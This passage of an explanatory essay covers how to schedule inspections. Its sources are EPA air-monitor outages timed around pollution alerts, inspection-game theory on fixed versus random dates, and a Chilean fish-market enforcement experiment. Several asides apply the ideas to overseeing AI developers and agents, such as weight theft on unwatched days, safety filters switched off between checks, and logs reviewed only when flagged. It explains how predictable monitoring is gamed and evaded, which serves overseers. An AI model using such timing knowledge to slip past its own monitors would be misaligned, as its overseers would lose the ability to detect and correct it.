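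One outage is weak evidence, so the researchers looked at all 21 alert episodes in Jersey City from 2007 to 2014. On ordinary days the monitor produced data 88 percent of the time. That figure fell by 10 percentage points in the week around an alert and by 28 on the day of the alert. To see how often chance would produce such a drop, they replaced the real alert dates with 21 random ones and repeated this 5,000 times. Only 1.4 percent of the random sets gave a result as extreme as the real one.

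They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors that were supposed to run every day. About 159 passed the 5 percent threshold, compared with about 68 expected by chance. The surplus came from monitors that lost data around alerts, not from monitors that recorded more. Suspicious monitors clustered in 14 metropolitan areas. In the Phoenix area, 23 of the 86 tested were suspicious, while Chicago had many monitors but very few suspicious ones. Within the same state, a monitor was 64 percent more likely to be suspicious if its county was failing a federal standard. Faulty equipment would not obviously cluster in this way.

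The outages could still have innocent causes. EPA officials told the researchers that agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for a pollution episode. If so, the outages should fall mostly before the alert, but in Jersey City the drop was deepest on the alert day and the day before it. Weather might also knock out equipment, but computer models the researchers trained to predict missing days from the weather did no better than always guessing that the monitor was working. The motive matters for blame, but the recorded average is too low either way. The researchers estimated that fine particles exceeded 15 micrograms on 23 percent of the suspicious monitors' missing days.

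The EPA had looked for the same pattern before Mu and colleagues published their study in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2026. In a preliminary 2022 analysis, its air quality office found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites and 36 of 1,536 ozone sites were missing more data on high-pollution days than on other days. It found no such tendency across the network as a whole. If the office used a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, it would flag about 67 particle sites and 77 ozone sites by chance alone. The totals are therefore weak evidence of a general problem, although individual sites on the list may deserve a visit.

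Ordinary audits are unlikely to catch this kind of timing. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency, EPA staff selected about 20 data points for detailed review. The Inspector General's staff estimated that the agency would submit about 446,000 entries over three years for fine particles alone, including nearly 3,000 codes explaining missing values. A computer can compare each code with that day's forecast, and auditors can then focus on the sites where missing values correlate with the forecast.

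Overseers can also penalize missing data. The EPA's Acid Rain Program requires power plants to measure their emissions continuously, and if a plant loses too many hours of sulfur dioxide data, the program fills the missing hours with the highest value from the previous 720. A plant that switches off its monitor to hide high emissions can end up with a worse record than if it had left the monitor on. Zou told Resources for the Future, a research institute, that this gives plants a very strong incentive to keep measuring. For outdoor air, Mu and colleagues suggest a milder version that fills each missing day with an estimate from nearby monitors or a model.

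### Can a regular cycle stay secret?

The EPA disputed the Inspector General's findings but accepted both recommendations. It stopped posting the calendar in December 2024 and now sends it only to air agencies and others who need it. It also promised that by 30 January 2026 it would build a tool to screen fine-particle monitors against other data. In September 2025 the Inspector General considered the first recommendation complete and the second pending. The Inspector General also noted that the intent was to screen regularly, which requires more than building a tool.

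Hiding the calendar probably won't help much as long as anyone who knows one monitored date can work out the rest of the cycle. Such dates are easy to find, because a technician has to visit the site to collect each filter and the EPA publishes daily readings with their dates. Agencies have 90 days after each quarter to submit their data, so the readings for January to March are due by the end of June. Anyone who looks them up can count forward to the monitored days in the second half of the year.

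The restriction also doesn't apply to the people Zou's evidence points to most directly. Local governments issue the warnings, and local agencies need the calendar to run their monitors, so secrecy can at best hide the dates from factories that don't ask for them.

Random dates would prevent anyone from predicting monitoring days by counting forward, but Zou sees practical problems with them. Staff have to prepare and collect the filters and send them to a laboratory, which is difficult at short notice. If the EPA drew the dates at the start of the year instead, local agencies would know them months ahead and might pass them on. Zou suggests monitoring one day in three might discourage most timing, but the 9 percent the Inspector General found at one-in-three sites makes that doubtful.

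Screening looks like the better of the two remedies because it works even if everyone knows the sampling dates, and it can catch agencies as well as polluters. The problem is also shrinking as agencies switch to continuous monitors. Intermittent sites fell from 58 percent of the fine-particle network in 2014 to 20 percent in 2023. But agencies can still choose when monitors are down, so the screening should cover daily and continuous monitors too.

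### The test in steps

The same test works in any field where some second record covers the unchecked time.

1. **List when checks happened.** This takes the planned schedule, a log of when each check really took place and the reason given for every missed one.
2. **Find an independent measure.** It has to cover checked and unchecked time alike, and its errors must not follow the schedule. Electricity use might serve for a factory and network traffic for AI agents, if the inspected party can't alter the record.
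3. **Compare the averages.** This takes dated values of the measure, along with the weekday, the season and anything else that affects it.
4. **Repeat the comparison where timing can't pay.** Useful data come from parties under constant watch, parties who face no penalty, and places where checks have ended. A gap that also appears there probably has an innocent cause.
5. **See whether the gap grows with the stakes.** The overseer needs to know how close each party was to a limit or penalty and what it knew at the time.
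6. **Compare missed checks with forecasts.** Whoever runs the monitor may have left a record of expecting trouble, such as an alert, a production plan or a launch date.
7. **Count the false flags.** This takes the number of tests, the number of results that point the wrong way, and a rerun with random dates.
8. **Ask for an explanation, then change the dates.** Maintenance logs and staffing records may settle the matter. If they don't, a gap that follows the new dates is strong evidence of timing.

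The third step often fails for lack of data. Suppose a factory's daily electricity use typically varies by 30 percent around its average and an inspector comes on 12 days a year. The standard error of the difference between inspected and uninspected days is

30% × √(1/12 + 1/353) ≈ 9%.

A gap has to be about twice that, or 18 percent, before the overseer can distinguish it from chance. Pooling data from 100 similar factories that vary independently would lower this threshold to about 1.8 percent. The overseer would then know that some factories were timing their electricity use, but would need more data on each one to find out which.

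## Choosing between fixed and random dates

Drawing inspection dates at random is often the right remedy when someone acts between checks, but a random schedule can also deter less than a published one, and for some purposes fixed dates are cheaper. Economists and mathematicians have studied the choice for decades, and their results seem to conflict. Most of the conflicts come from different assumptions about penalties, how long the effects of misconduct last, and whether anyone believes the overseer will turn up.

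### Why neither side can be predictable

The theory began with arms control in the 1960s. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, survey how it spread from there to other fields in which inspection is mandatory. In the basic game, an overseer decides whether to inspect and an inspected party decides whether to violate, and neither sees the other's choice first. Kolokoltsov and colleagues give this example, with the party's payoff first in each cell:

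| | Overseer inspects | Overseer stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Party violates | −1, 1 | 2, −2 |
| Party complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the overseer always inspects, the party complies, and the overseer pays for visits that find nothing. That gives the overseer a reason to stop, but the party then violates, which gives the overseer a reason to start again. No pair of predictable choices is stable, so both sides have to choose at random.

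Each side's probability follows from the other side's payoffs. With these numbers, the deterrence condition gives an inspection probability of two thirds, the point at which the party stops gaining from violating. If the party violates with probability v, the overseer expects a payoff of v − (1 − v) from inspecting and −2v from not inspecting. These are equal when v is one quarter.

If the law changes so that a violator who gets caught loses 4 instead of 1, the overseer needs to inspect only one time in three, but the party still violates a quarter of the time because the overseer's payoffs haven't changed. Kolokoltsov and colleagues attribute the general point to Tsebelis, who argued that heavier penalties change how often authorities enforce the law but not the crime rate. The argument fails if the overseer keeps the fines, as in Kolokoltsov and colleagues' more general version of the game,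 because heavier fines then make inspecting more worthwhile and so reduce violations.

An overseer can also escape by committing to an inspection rate. If it announces that it will inspect slightly more than two thirds of the time but keeps the dates secret, and everyone believes the announcement, the party does best to comply every time. Game theorists call this inspector leadership.

### Visits that the party can count

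Real overseers usually have a fixed number of visits. The mathematician Melvin Dresher devised a game in which the overseer has fewer visits than there are days, and the inspected party can count the visits as they happen. After the last visit, the party can break the rules on any remaining day without being caught by an inspection.

*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general solution of this game, including the overseer's best probability of visiting on each day. With one visit left, n days to go and a fine of b times the gain, the overseer should visit today with probability 1/(n + b). If there are six days and the fine equals the gain, the probability is one in seven on the first day. If the visit hasn't happened yet, the probability rises to one in six on the second day and one in three on the fifth, and the overseer visits on the last day for certain. Seen from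 the start, the visit has a one-in-seven chance of falling on each of the first five days and a two-in-seven chance of falling on the last.

If the fine is nine times the gain, the chance of a visit is one in fifteen on each of the first five days and two in three on the last. The overseer usually waits until the last day because a heavy penalty deters only while a visit is still to come.

Von Stengel's main finding is that these odds don't depend on how many violations the party plans or how much it gains from each. The overseer can therefore follow the schedule without knowing whether it has already missed a violation, such as a theft of nuclear material. If the overseer commits to the schedule, the party complies as long as at least one visit remains. In the model, a visit always detects a violation in progress, and detection ends the game.

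Many schedules that look random share the weakness of Dresher's game. A company that gets its one surprise visit of the calendar year in January knows that it won't be visited again for at least eleven months. If an overseer visits on one day in every six, chosen with equal odds, and the party can see the visit, the party knows it won't be inspected on the days that remain, which average two and a half in each six.

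### The constant hazard rate

An overseer can avoid this by fixing the daily chance of a visit instead of the number of visits. Suppose it rolls a die every morning and inspects whenever it rolls a six. It still inspects one day in six on average, but a visit yesterday doesn't change the chance of one today. The chance that a check comes in the next short interval, given that it hasn't come yet, is called the hazard rate, and with the die it is the same every day.

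If checks can come at any moment at a constant rate r, the chance that one comes before a trace of t days disappears is

1 − e^(−rt).

If checks come at random at a constant rate, the chance that one happens while the act's trace lasts is the same whenever the act begins. With one check a year on average and a trace that lasts 30 days, that chance is about 7.9 percent, compared with zero for a party that times the act around a known yearly check.

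Random dates therefore remove the safe period, but they don't make detection likely. About twelve in thirteen acts with a 30-day trace would go undetected, and the threat would deter only a party that stood to lose about 13 times what it gained. The overseer would need more than eight random checks a year for an even chance of finding such an act, and about 36 for a 95 percent chance.

The comparison changes as traces last longer. The table assumes one check a year.

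| Trace lasts | Known date, party times the act | Known date, party ignores the schedule | Random dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| 90 days | 0% | 25% | 22% |
| 180 days | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| 365 days | 100% | 100% | 63% |

Fixed dates are clearly better in the last row. If the records survive until the next check, a yearly visit on a known date can find everything. Random visits sometimes bunch together and leave long gaps. If they averaged one a year, 37 percent of years would pass without any. Similarly, a check every 30 days finds every trace that lasts 30 days, while random checks at the same average rate find 63 percent of them.

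If an auditor can read 13 months of complete and unaltered logs, hiding the date of a yearly audit does little to improve the check of those logs. Hiding the date still helps with anything the company can fix just before the audit, such as the state of a kitchen or the settings of a safety filter.

### When a known day deters more

Spreading checks evenly can also make the chance of a check on any one day too low to deter violations. That doesn't happen in the earlier example, where a monitor runs one day in six, the gain from a violation is 1 and the penalty is 10. There, checking on a random day deters violations on all six days, while checking on a known day deters them only on that day.

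If the penalty is 4 instead, the expected loss under a random schedule is 4/6, or about 0.7, which is less than the gain from violating on any day. A published inspection date still deters violations on that day, because the party faces a certain loss of 4. The published schedule therefore deters violations on one day, and the random schedule on none. The better schedule changes at a penalty of 6, where one sixth of the penalty equals the gain.

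An overseer with a small penalty can do better than checking on a single known day by announcing a few possible days and deciding at random whether to check on each. A penalty of 4 deters a violation if the chance of a check is above one in four. The overseer could announce three possible days and give each a one-in-three chance of a check, independently of the others. It would still make one check on average, and it would deter violations on all three days.

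| Penalty | Random over six days | One known day | Random over the best number of announced days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 days deterred | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is the logic of Lazear's speeding example, in which a small police force does better to announce which roads it is watching. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, summarize the version Lazear published in 2006: monitoring should be predictable when it is very costly and random otherwise. They group it with a 2010 paper by Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, since both are about how to get the most compliance from limited monitoring. A police crackdown can work the same way. If the police concentrate officers on one stretch of road for one weekend and tell drivers, they can raise the chance of a fine there enough to deter speeding. They can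 choose the weekend at random, as long as drivers hear about it before they set out.

Concentrating checks helps only if the violations it prevents don't move to another time or place. A driver who slows down on a watched road has no particular reason to speed more on the next one. In Zou's air-pollution data, polluters who cut back on monitored days apparently didn't make up for it later, so even predictable monitoring made the air cleaner on one day in six. But someone who wants to copy an AI model's weights needs to do it only once. If the developer announces that it will watch on Mondays, that person can wait until Tuesday, and the developer gains nothing. To deter a single act that can be moved to another day, an overseer whose penalty is small has to raise it, check more often or make the traces last longer.

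### Inspecting to learn and inspecting to deter

So far we have assumed that the overseer only wants to stop violations. An overseer may also want to know the current state of what it inspects. School inspections, for example, give head teachers a reason to work and help parents choose a school.

Varas and colleagues built a model that includes both aims. A firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random moments, and effort makes high quality more likely. The firm earns more when its reputation is better, but the public learns the true quality only when a regulator inspects and publishes the result. There are no fines. The regulator commits to an inspection schedule and wants the firm to make full effort at all times.

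Today's effort benefits the firm only if an inspection comes before the effect of that effort wears off. Let d be the rate at which the value of today's effort fades, which depends on how impatient the firm is and how quickly quality changes. Let T be the time until the next inspection. The firm keeps making the effort if the average of e^(−dT) is at least a threshold q, which is higher when effort costs more.

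With fixed dates, the firm is most tempted to slack right after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. The longest interval between inspections that prevents slacking is ln(1/q)/d. With random inspections at a constant rate, the temptation is the same every day, and the lowest rate that prevents slacking is dq/(1 − q).

A random schedule can require fewer than half as many inspections as a fixed one. In one of the paper's numerical illustrations, d is 1.1 and q is 0.22. If the unit of time is a year, fixed inspections must take place about every 17 months, while random ones are needed only every 3.2 years on average. A fixed schedule wastes money because the firm's incentive to work is much stronger than necessary in the months before each visit.

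When the regulator cares only about information, fixed dates are best. Just after an inspection, the regulator knows the firm's quality and would learn almost nothing from a second visit a week later. Its uncertainty grows with time and then levels off, so there is a best time to inspect again, which a random schedule will usually miss.

A regulator with both aims should combine the two schedules. It keeps a list of recently inspected firms and leaves them alone for a set period, which may depend on how they did last time. When the period ends, it inspects some of them immediately and moves the others to a second list, from which it draws firms for inspection at a constant hazard rate. The longer the period, the larger the share it has to inspect immediately. With the numbers above, that share would be 21 percent after six months, 57 percent after a year and 100 percent after 17 months, which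 is the same as the fixed schedule.

The quiet period is safe in this model because neglect has lasting effects. A firm that lets its quality slide in the quiet months will probably still be in poor shape when inspections resume. If an act leaves a trace for only a few days, the quiet period is a coverage gap that anyone who knows they are on the first list can use. Accordingly, Varas and colleagues find that when quality changes very quickly, the best schedule is random from the start.

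They also find that costly inspections favor random dates. Lazear reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion because the two models have different goals. Lazear's police have a limited budget and accept that they can't stop everyone, so they concentrate on the places where they can. The regulator in the newer model wants full effort all the time and looks for the cheapest way to get it. An overseer should therefore spread its checks evenly and unpredictably if its budget and penalties are enough to deter violations everywhere, and concentrate them if not.

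If fines were unlimited, a tiny chance of inspection would provide enough incentive, and the schedule would hardly matter. Varas and colleagues expect that adding limited fines would move the best schedule toward fixed reviews, because the fines would supply some of the incentive and leave the regulator freer to inspect when it would learn most.

Real inspection systems fit the model loosely. American restaurants get random hygiene inspections, while aircraft get certain checks every 400 to 600 flight hours. The best evidence that random visits change behavior comes from American workplace safety. According to Varas and colleagues, Levine and coauthors found in 2012 that injury rates fell 9.4 percent at companies subject to random inspections, compared with companies that had none. This supports inspecting, but the study didn't compare random dates with fixed ones.

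### Preventing breakdowns and achieving breakthroughs

The choice also depends on the kind of work. Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, cite a result that when overseers can commit to a schedule, random inspections give better incentives if the inspected party has to prevent a breakdown, and fixed ones do if it has to achieve a breakthrough.

Suppose a safety engineer's neglect would cause a serious accident about once a year on average. If the next inspection is exactly a year away, the chance that it comes before an accident is only 37 percent. The engineer may see little point in preparing for it, because the plant probably won't last that long. If inspections come at random, averaging one a year, the chance that one comes before an accident is 50 percent, so the same number of visits poses a bigger threat to the engineer.

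When a researcher is working toward a discovery, by contrast, a fixed inspection date costs the funder less than a random one. Suppose that hard work produces the discovery after a year on average and that the project then ends. An idle researcher discovers nothing and so is certain to be inspected under either schedule. But the funder pays for an inspection only if the project is still running. If the researcher works hard, the chance that it is still running is 37 percent with a visit fixed for one year ahead and 50 percent with a random one.

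This result assumes that an inspection can uncover neglect from any time since the last visit and that failing it ends the project. When neglect doesn't change the project's length, the two schedules cost the same. In the model of Varas and colleagues, where a firm can recover from past neglect before the inspector arrives, random dates provide incentives at a strictly lower cost. Much of the case for random dates therefore seems to depend on whether a party can fix problems at short notice. An AI developer that has switched off a safety filter can switch it on again in minutes. Keeping such filters working also means preventing breakdowns, so both considerations favor random checks.

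### Will the overseer actually come?

Nearly all of these arguments for random dates assume that the overseer will carry out the visits it promised. Achim and Knoepfle drop that assumption and add self-reporting. In their model, a party can fall out of compliance despite its best efforts. The party notices immediately and tells the overseer whether it is compliant.

While the party reports that it is compliant, the overseer inspects at fixed intervals and imposes the largest possible fine if it finds the report is false. The overseer doesn't inspect while the party admits to a breach, but the party pays a continuing fine. Each new breach also carries a one-time fine, which is reduced for early disclosure. Without the reduction, a party might keep quiet and hope to be compliant again by the next inspection.

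Fixed dates are best here because the overseer can't commit to inspecting, not because the party self-reports. Since the reports are truthful, the overseer knows the result of every inspection in advance, and each one costs money and finds nothing new. The overseer keeps inspecting only because the party would conclude from a missed visit that nobody is watching, and would then stop making an effort.

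A missed visit is obvious when the date is fixed. When dates are random, the inspected party can't tell whether a year without a visit is due to chance or to the overseer skipping inspections. If the overseer promises an average of one visit a year, a gap would have to last three years before it looked suspicious, since honest random draws would produce a gap that long about 5 percent of the time. An overseer could save money by skipping visits for years before anyone noticed, and the promise does little to deter a party that expects this.

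If the overseer can commit, random inspections are cheaper in this model too. As the state of compliance changes faster, the cost of fixed inspections rises without limit, while the cost of random ones falls. Making random draws believable is therefore worth some trouble. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, the working paper behind the article, suggest having one institution plan the inspections and another carry them out, or sampling whom to inspect and keeping public records that anyone can verify.

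An overseer that inspects many parties can show its diligence sooner by publishing its yearly total of visits. If it promises each of 100 companies an average of one random visit a year, it should make about 100 visits in total, and honest draws would produce fewer than 80 in only about 2 percent of years. The public could detect an idle overseer from this total much sooner than any single company could from its own visits.

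Self-reporting can't replace inspections altogether. Achim and Knoepfle point to Boeing, which by 2018 was certifying nearly all of its own work under an arrangement with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional investigation largely blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA." Penalties for false reports also have to be large enough to make firms report truthfully. Achim and Knoepfle describe a 2015 model by Kim in which random inspections work better if fines can achieve this, and periodic ones work better if they can't.

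### Letting past findings choose the dates

Many overseers now use data to decide where to inspect next. New York City did this to find illegally divided apartments, which are a fire hazard. According to an account quoted in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026), inspectors found conditions bad enough to order people out in 13 percent of cases before the city used the data, and in more than 70 percent after.

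An overseer gets new data only from the sites they inspect, so a high success rate can hide a problem. In the model of Che and colleagues, the risk at a site rises and falls unseen. An overseer who inspects only when the current data justify the cost will stop once a site looks safe, and then fail to notice when it becomes dangerous. In the long run, this overseer does no better than one who ignores the data.

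The overseer does better by continuing to inspect at a reduced rate after a site starts to look safe, to keep learning. This also helps with the problem of commitment, because the overseer now has its own reason to keep inspecting. Parties can therefore expect inspections to continue, and they violate less. The advantage disappears if the parties have the same data, because they can then work out what the overseer believes and when it is likely to relax.

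These results come from a model, and the New York figures don't test them. They still suggest that anyone who uses a risk score to direct checks should keep the score confidential and reserve some checks for sites with low scores. For example, a developer that reviews only the AI agent sessions its software flags would learn very little about new kinds of misconduct that the software doesn't recognize.

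### A decision table

"Large" in the table means that the penalty, multiplied by the chance of detection at the average rate of checks, exceeds the gain from violating. If a case fits more than one row, the overseer should start with the worst harm it needs to prevent and add other checks if the budget allows.

| Aim | Size of penalty | Type of harm | Self-reporting | Recommended schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
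| Deter at all times | Large | Quick acts with short traces, or safeguards that can lapse and be restored | Not needed | Random checks at a constant hazard rate |
| Deter as much as the budget allows | Small | Harm that adds up day by day and doesn't move elsewhere | Not needed | Announce a few days or sites and check those at random |
| Prevent a single grave act | Small | An act the party can easily postpone | Not reliable | Neither schedule is enough: raise the penalty, check more often or lengthen the traces |
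| Find acts afterwards | Any | Acts whose records last until the next check | Not needed | Fixed dates, no further apart than the records last |
| Learn how things stand | Any | Conditions that change slowly | Useful | Fixed reviews |
| Learn and deter | Mainly loss of reputation | Neglect that still shows months later | Not needed | A quiet period after each inspection, then random checks |
| Keep a project moving toward a breakthrough | Loss of the project | Delay or diverted funds | Not needed | Fixed reviews |
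| Have the party disclose its own breaches | Large for false reports, reduced for early disclosure | Lapses that persist for a while | Required | Random checks if the overseer can prove that it carries them out, otherwise fixed dates |

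## Deciding how often to inspect when the inspected party learns

Extra checks may deter fewer violations once the inspected party learns how the overseer works. If every check were equally likely to catch a violation, doubling the number of checks would roughly double the chance of detection, as long as that chance was small. But the inspected party sees some of the overseer's methods at every visit, and by the tenth it may know where the inspector looks and which excuses work. A field experiment in Chile tested whether extra visits still help when this happens.

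### The September hake ban

Overfishing threatens Pacific hake, the fish that low- and middle-income Chileans eat most. Chile bans catching and selling it every September, when it reproduces. The fishermen work at night from hundreds of scattered villages, so the national fisheries agency, Sernapesca, decided to enforce the ban at street markets instead.

In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) set the agency's September 2015 inspection schedule for 280 markets in central Chile. Vendors move between these markets in groups called circuits, selling at one market every Sunday and Wednesday, for example, and at another every Tuesday and Friday. The researchers randomly assigned 83 of the 106 circuits to inspections and 23 to none. Inspectors were to visit 39 of the 83 on the same days each week and the other 44 on days that varied at random. Separately, the researchers assigned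 49 of the 83 to one visit a week and the other 34 to more than one, usually two. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

Sernapesca couldn't tell from its own records whether the visits worked, because a vendor who successfully hid the fish would look compliant. The researchers trained 29 mystery shoppers, who visited stalls about 900 times and asked for hake even when none was on display. The shoppers didn't know which circuits were due for inspections, and the inspectors didn't know about the study.

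### Fewer sales under unpredictable visits

The share of stalls selling hake fell by 36 percentage points during the month even in the comparison group, which inspectors visited only a few times and by mistake. The table shows the additional fall in inspected circuits, counting hidden fish and fish sold as frozen. Each inspected circuit appears in two rows, once for predictability and once for frequency.

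| Visits | Circuits | Additional fall in sales | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | 44 | 19.2 points | $4.51 |
| Predictable | 39 | 6.0 points | $13.11 |
| Low frequency | 49 | 16.2 points | $4.13 |
| High frequency | 34 | 7.0 points | $17.79 |

Unpredictable visits did better than predictable ones. If predictability made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance only 3.6 percent of the time. The effect of predictable visits was too small to distinguish from zero. Unpredictable visits cost the agency about 10 percent more because staff had to be on call, but their cost per fish saved was about a third that of predictable visits.

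The result for frequency is much less certain. If frequency made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that large 28 percent of the time. That figure implies that the data are compatible with anything from frequent visits doing about 7 points better to doing 26 points worse. The abstract says that frequent audits were less effective, which is more than the test supports. It's fairer to say that the extra visits cost much more and brought no visible benefit.

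These four estimates are the same as in an earlier version of the study, *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018). Its results table included no test of the difference between frequent and infrequent visits, so the claim that frequent monitoring "backfires" looked firmer than it was.

Inspectors also made few visits. According to the agency's reports, low-frequency circuits received an average of 1.4 visits over the month and high-frequency circuits 4.1, and almost a third of the circuits assigned to inspections received none. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effects of daily inspections. The number of visits doesn't explain the advantage of unpredictability, though, since unpredictable and predictable circuits received similar numbers, averaging 2.7 and 2.4.

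### What each visit teaches

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the results with a model in which a visit raises the vendor's estimate of how often inspectors come, which discourages selling. But the visit also shows the vendor how inspectors search, which makes it easier to avoid being caught at the next one.

In the deterrence condition, pF > g, the vendor's p is the chance of a visit multiplied by the chance that the visit leads to a fine. Suppose that selling hake gains 1 and the fine is 10. A vendor who expects a visit on 20 percent of days and doesn't know how to hide fish faces an expected fine of 2, and so doesn't sell. After several visits, the vendor expects inspectors on 40 percent of days but has learned to hide fish, so that only one visit in five leads to a fine. The expected fine falls to 0.4 × 0.2 × 10 = 0.8. If hiding the fish costs 0.1 in lost sales, selling gains 0.9, so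 the vendor starts selling again even though visits seem twice as likely.

The shoppers saw two such tricks. Some vendors kept hake in a cooler behind their price boards. Others put fresh fish on ice and claimed it had been frozen since August. The ban covered frozen hake too, but inspectors rarely fined vendors who made this claim. Stalls without a freezer were, if anything, more likely to sell "frozen" fish, and many vendors admitted to the shoppers that it was fresh.

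Hiding and freezing both spread during the month. By the last week, nearly 70 percent of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits hid or froze it, and after a fourth visit almost all of them did. Shoppers found neither trick in comparison markets more than 10 kilometers from any market assigned to inspections. If hidden and frozen fish are not counted, inspections without the information campaign that the researchers also tested appear to have cut sales by 17.8 points. Counting those fish lowers the estimate to 13.0 points, which is no longer statistically significant.

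In the 2018 version, hiding was about 3.5 times as common under frequent, predictable visits as in any other inspected group, which fits the idea that vendors learn fastest from a routine they see often. But the later version drops the comparison, and shoppers found hidden fish at only 3.2 percent of stalls in inspected circuits. With about 20 sightings at most, the ratio could easily have been quite different.

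Vendors also seem to have learned where inspectors went. In the second half of the month, they cut sales by a further 9 points for each additional market in the circuit that inspectors had visited, compared with circuits where visits were concentrated in one place. This evidence is weaker than the main results because Sernapesca chose the markets within each circuit partly for convenience.

Learning makes frequent visits worse for a time, but in the model a vendor's skill at hiding eventually levels off, and from then on extra visits only add to the vendor's risk. If hiding in the example never works more than four times in five, a vendor who expects a visit on more than 45 percent of days will once again stop selling. The simulation shows the same pattern, with frequent visits doing better at first, worse for a while, and better again toward the end.

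### How far the Chilean result applies

The experiment covered small sellers of one product for one month. Most of them had probably never faced regular inspections before, since Sernapesca enforced the ban more consistently that year than in earlier ones. They may therefore have been learning most during that month. The researchers also hadn't specified their tests of learning in advance, and EconPapers' *Details about Andres Gonzalez Lira* still listed the study as a working paper in August 2024.

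A chemical company that has dealt with the same regulator for 20 years may have little left to learn from another visit, so more visits could simply deter it more. Extra visits seem most likely to deter less than expected when the inspections are new, the method is always the same and hiding is easy. An AI developer that has just started to receive outside auditors meets at least the first condition.

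Adaptation can also take much longer than a month. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite a 2008 study by Banerjee and coauthors of a scheme in India that punished nurses for absence. It worked at first, but health officials undermined it, and within 18 months it had no effect. An overseer who evaluates a new inspection program only in its first few months could easily miss such a decline.

### Random schedules that a party can learn

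Even the unpredictable visits in Chile followed a pattern, because the researchers varied the day but kept the number of visits per week constant. If inspectors had followed this plan exactly, a vendor scheduled for one visit a week who saw them on Tuesday could have sold hake safely for the rest of the week. A schedule without the weekly limit might have worked even better.

Many overseers create a longer safe period by setting a minimum interval between visits, usually to spread the burden fairly. Suppose a regulator visits each restaurant at random about once a year, but never within six months of the last visit. A violation that leaves a trace for 30 days then can't be caught if it happens in the first five months or so after a visit. If visits still average one a year, the chance of catching the same violation later rises to about 15 percent, compared with 8 percent under a constant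 hazard rate, but a careful violator would comply during those later months anyway.

Annual quotas have a similar effect. If every site must have exactly one visit per calendar year, a site faces no further inspection that year once its visit is over, as in Dresher's game. For a site not yet visited by the end of June, the chance of a visit rises from one in six in July to certainty in December if it is still waiting then.

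A quota for the whole agency can also reveal when visits are likely. Suppose an agency has to complete 600 inspections a year and has done only 400 by the end of September. It must then speed up from 44 a month to 67, so every site's risk of being inspected is about 50 percent higher for the rest of the year. If the agency is ahead of schedule, it may stop early and do no inspections in December. Anyone who reads its monthly figures can predict either pattern.

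Instead of setting an agency-wide quota, the overseer can let the total number of visits vary. Random draws that average 600 visits a year will usually produce between about 550 and 650. Where the law requires a yearly visit to every site, the overseer can add random extra visits. If half the sites get an extra visit in an average year, a site that has just had its compulsory visit has about a 4 percent chance of another within 30 days. This is a weak deterrent, but the site can no longer be certain that it won't be inspected during that time.

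### Lightning does strike twice

People may relax after an inspection even when the schedule gives them no reason to. *Dynamic Behaviour in Tax Evasion* (Luigi Mittone, 2006) reports laboratory games in which players declared their income over many rounds and faced random audits. Compliance tended to drop immediately after an audit. This is known as the bomb-crater effect, after soldiers who sheltered in fresh shell craters because they believed no shell would land in the same place twice.

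The belief is mistaken only if the overseer draws each date independently. If the overseer avoids places it has just visited, a party that relaxes after an inspection is judging the risk correctly.

Real taxpayers don't all react like the players in the laboratory. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw) studied random audits of individuals in Britain and found that people reported more tax for several years after an audit. An audit can teach people what the tax authority knows about them as well as how it searches. *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior* (DeBacker and colleagues, 2015) found that American corporations avoided tax more aggressively for a few years after an audit, then cut back sharply. A corporation that expects several years between audits has good reason to behave this way.

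An overseer shouldn't assume either reaction. If it has an independent measure of conduct, it can check whether conduct worsens in the first weeks after a visit. If it does, repeat visits in those weeks are more useful than visits at other times, until the inspected parties notice the change in timing.

### Drawing the dates

Someone other than the inspectors should draw the dates using a computer or a table of random numbers, because people who try to choose at random tend to avoid repeats. That person should also keep a sealed record of every date drawn, including the dates of visits that staff later cancel or move. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the gaps between visits came from chance or from an inspector's preferences, such as avoiding Fridays.

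The draw has to allow a second visit soon after the first, and the overseer has to make that visit when it is drawn. This is easy to check afterwards. If 100 companies each get one random visit a year on average, about eight of the 100 visits should be followed by another to the same company within 30 days. The chance of no such repeats is less than one in 3,000, so a year without any is strong evidence that someone is avoiding them. Companies may complain that a quick repeat is unfair, so it helps to explain the rule to them beforehand.

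Changing the inspection date does little against a party that has learned the method. The 2018 version of the Chilean study cites a model by Deniz Okat in which people who repeatedly face the same audit method can learn to exploit its weaknesses. Sernapesca's inspectors could have opened the coolers, or fined vendors for frozen hake, as the ban allowed. An AI developer's auditor could start from the access logs on one visit and from network traffic on the next.

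A new method may still move the problem elsewhere. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak describe how, when Ecuador's tax authority got better information about firms' revenues, firms reported higher revenues but also higher costs, and their total tax hardly changed. An overseer that improves one part of a check should therefore look at the parts it did not change.

An overseer can best decide how often to visit by running a trial. It can randomly give some sites more visits than others, as in Chile, and compare the sites for at least a year. If the extra visits don't improve conduct, the overseer should change its method before paying for more visits.

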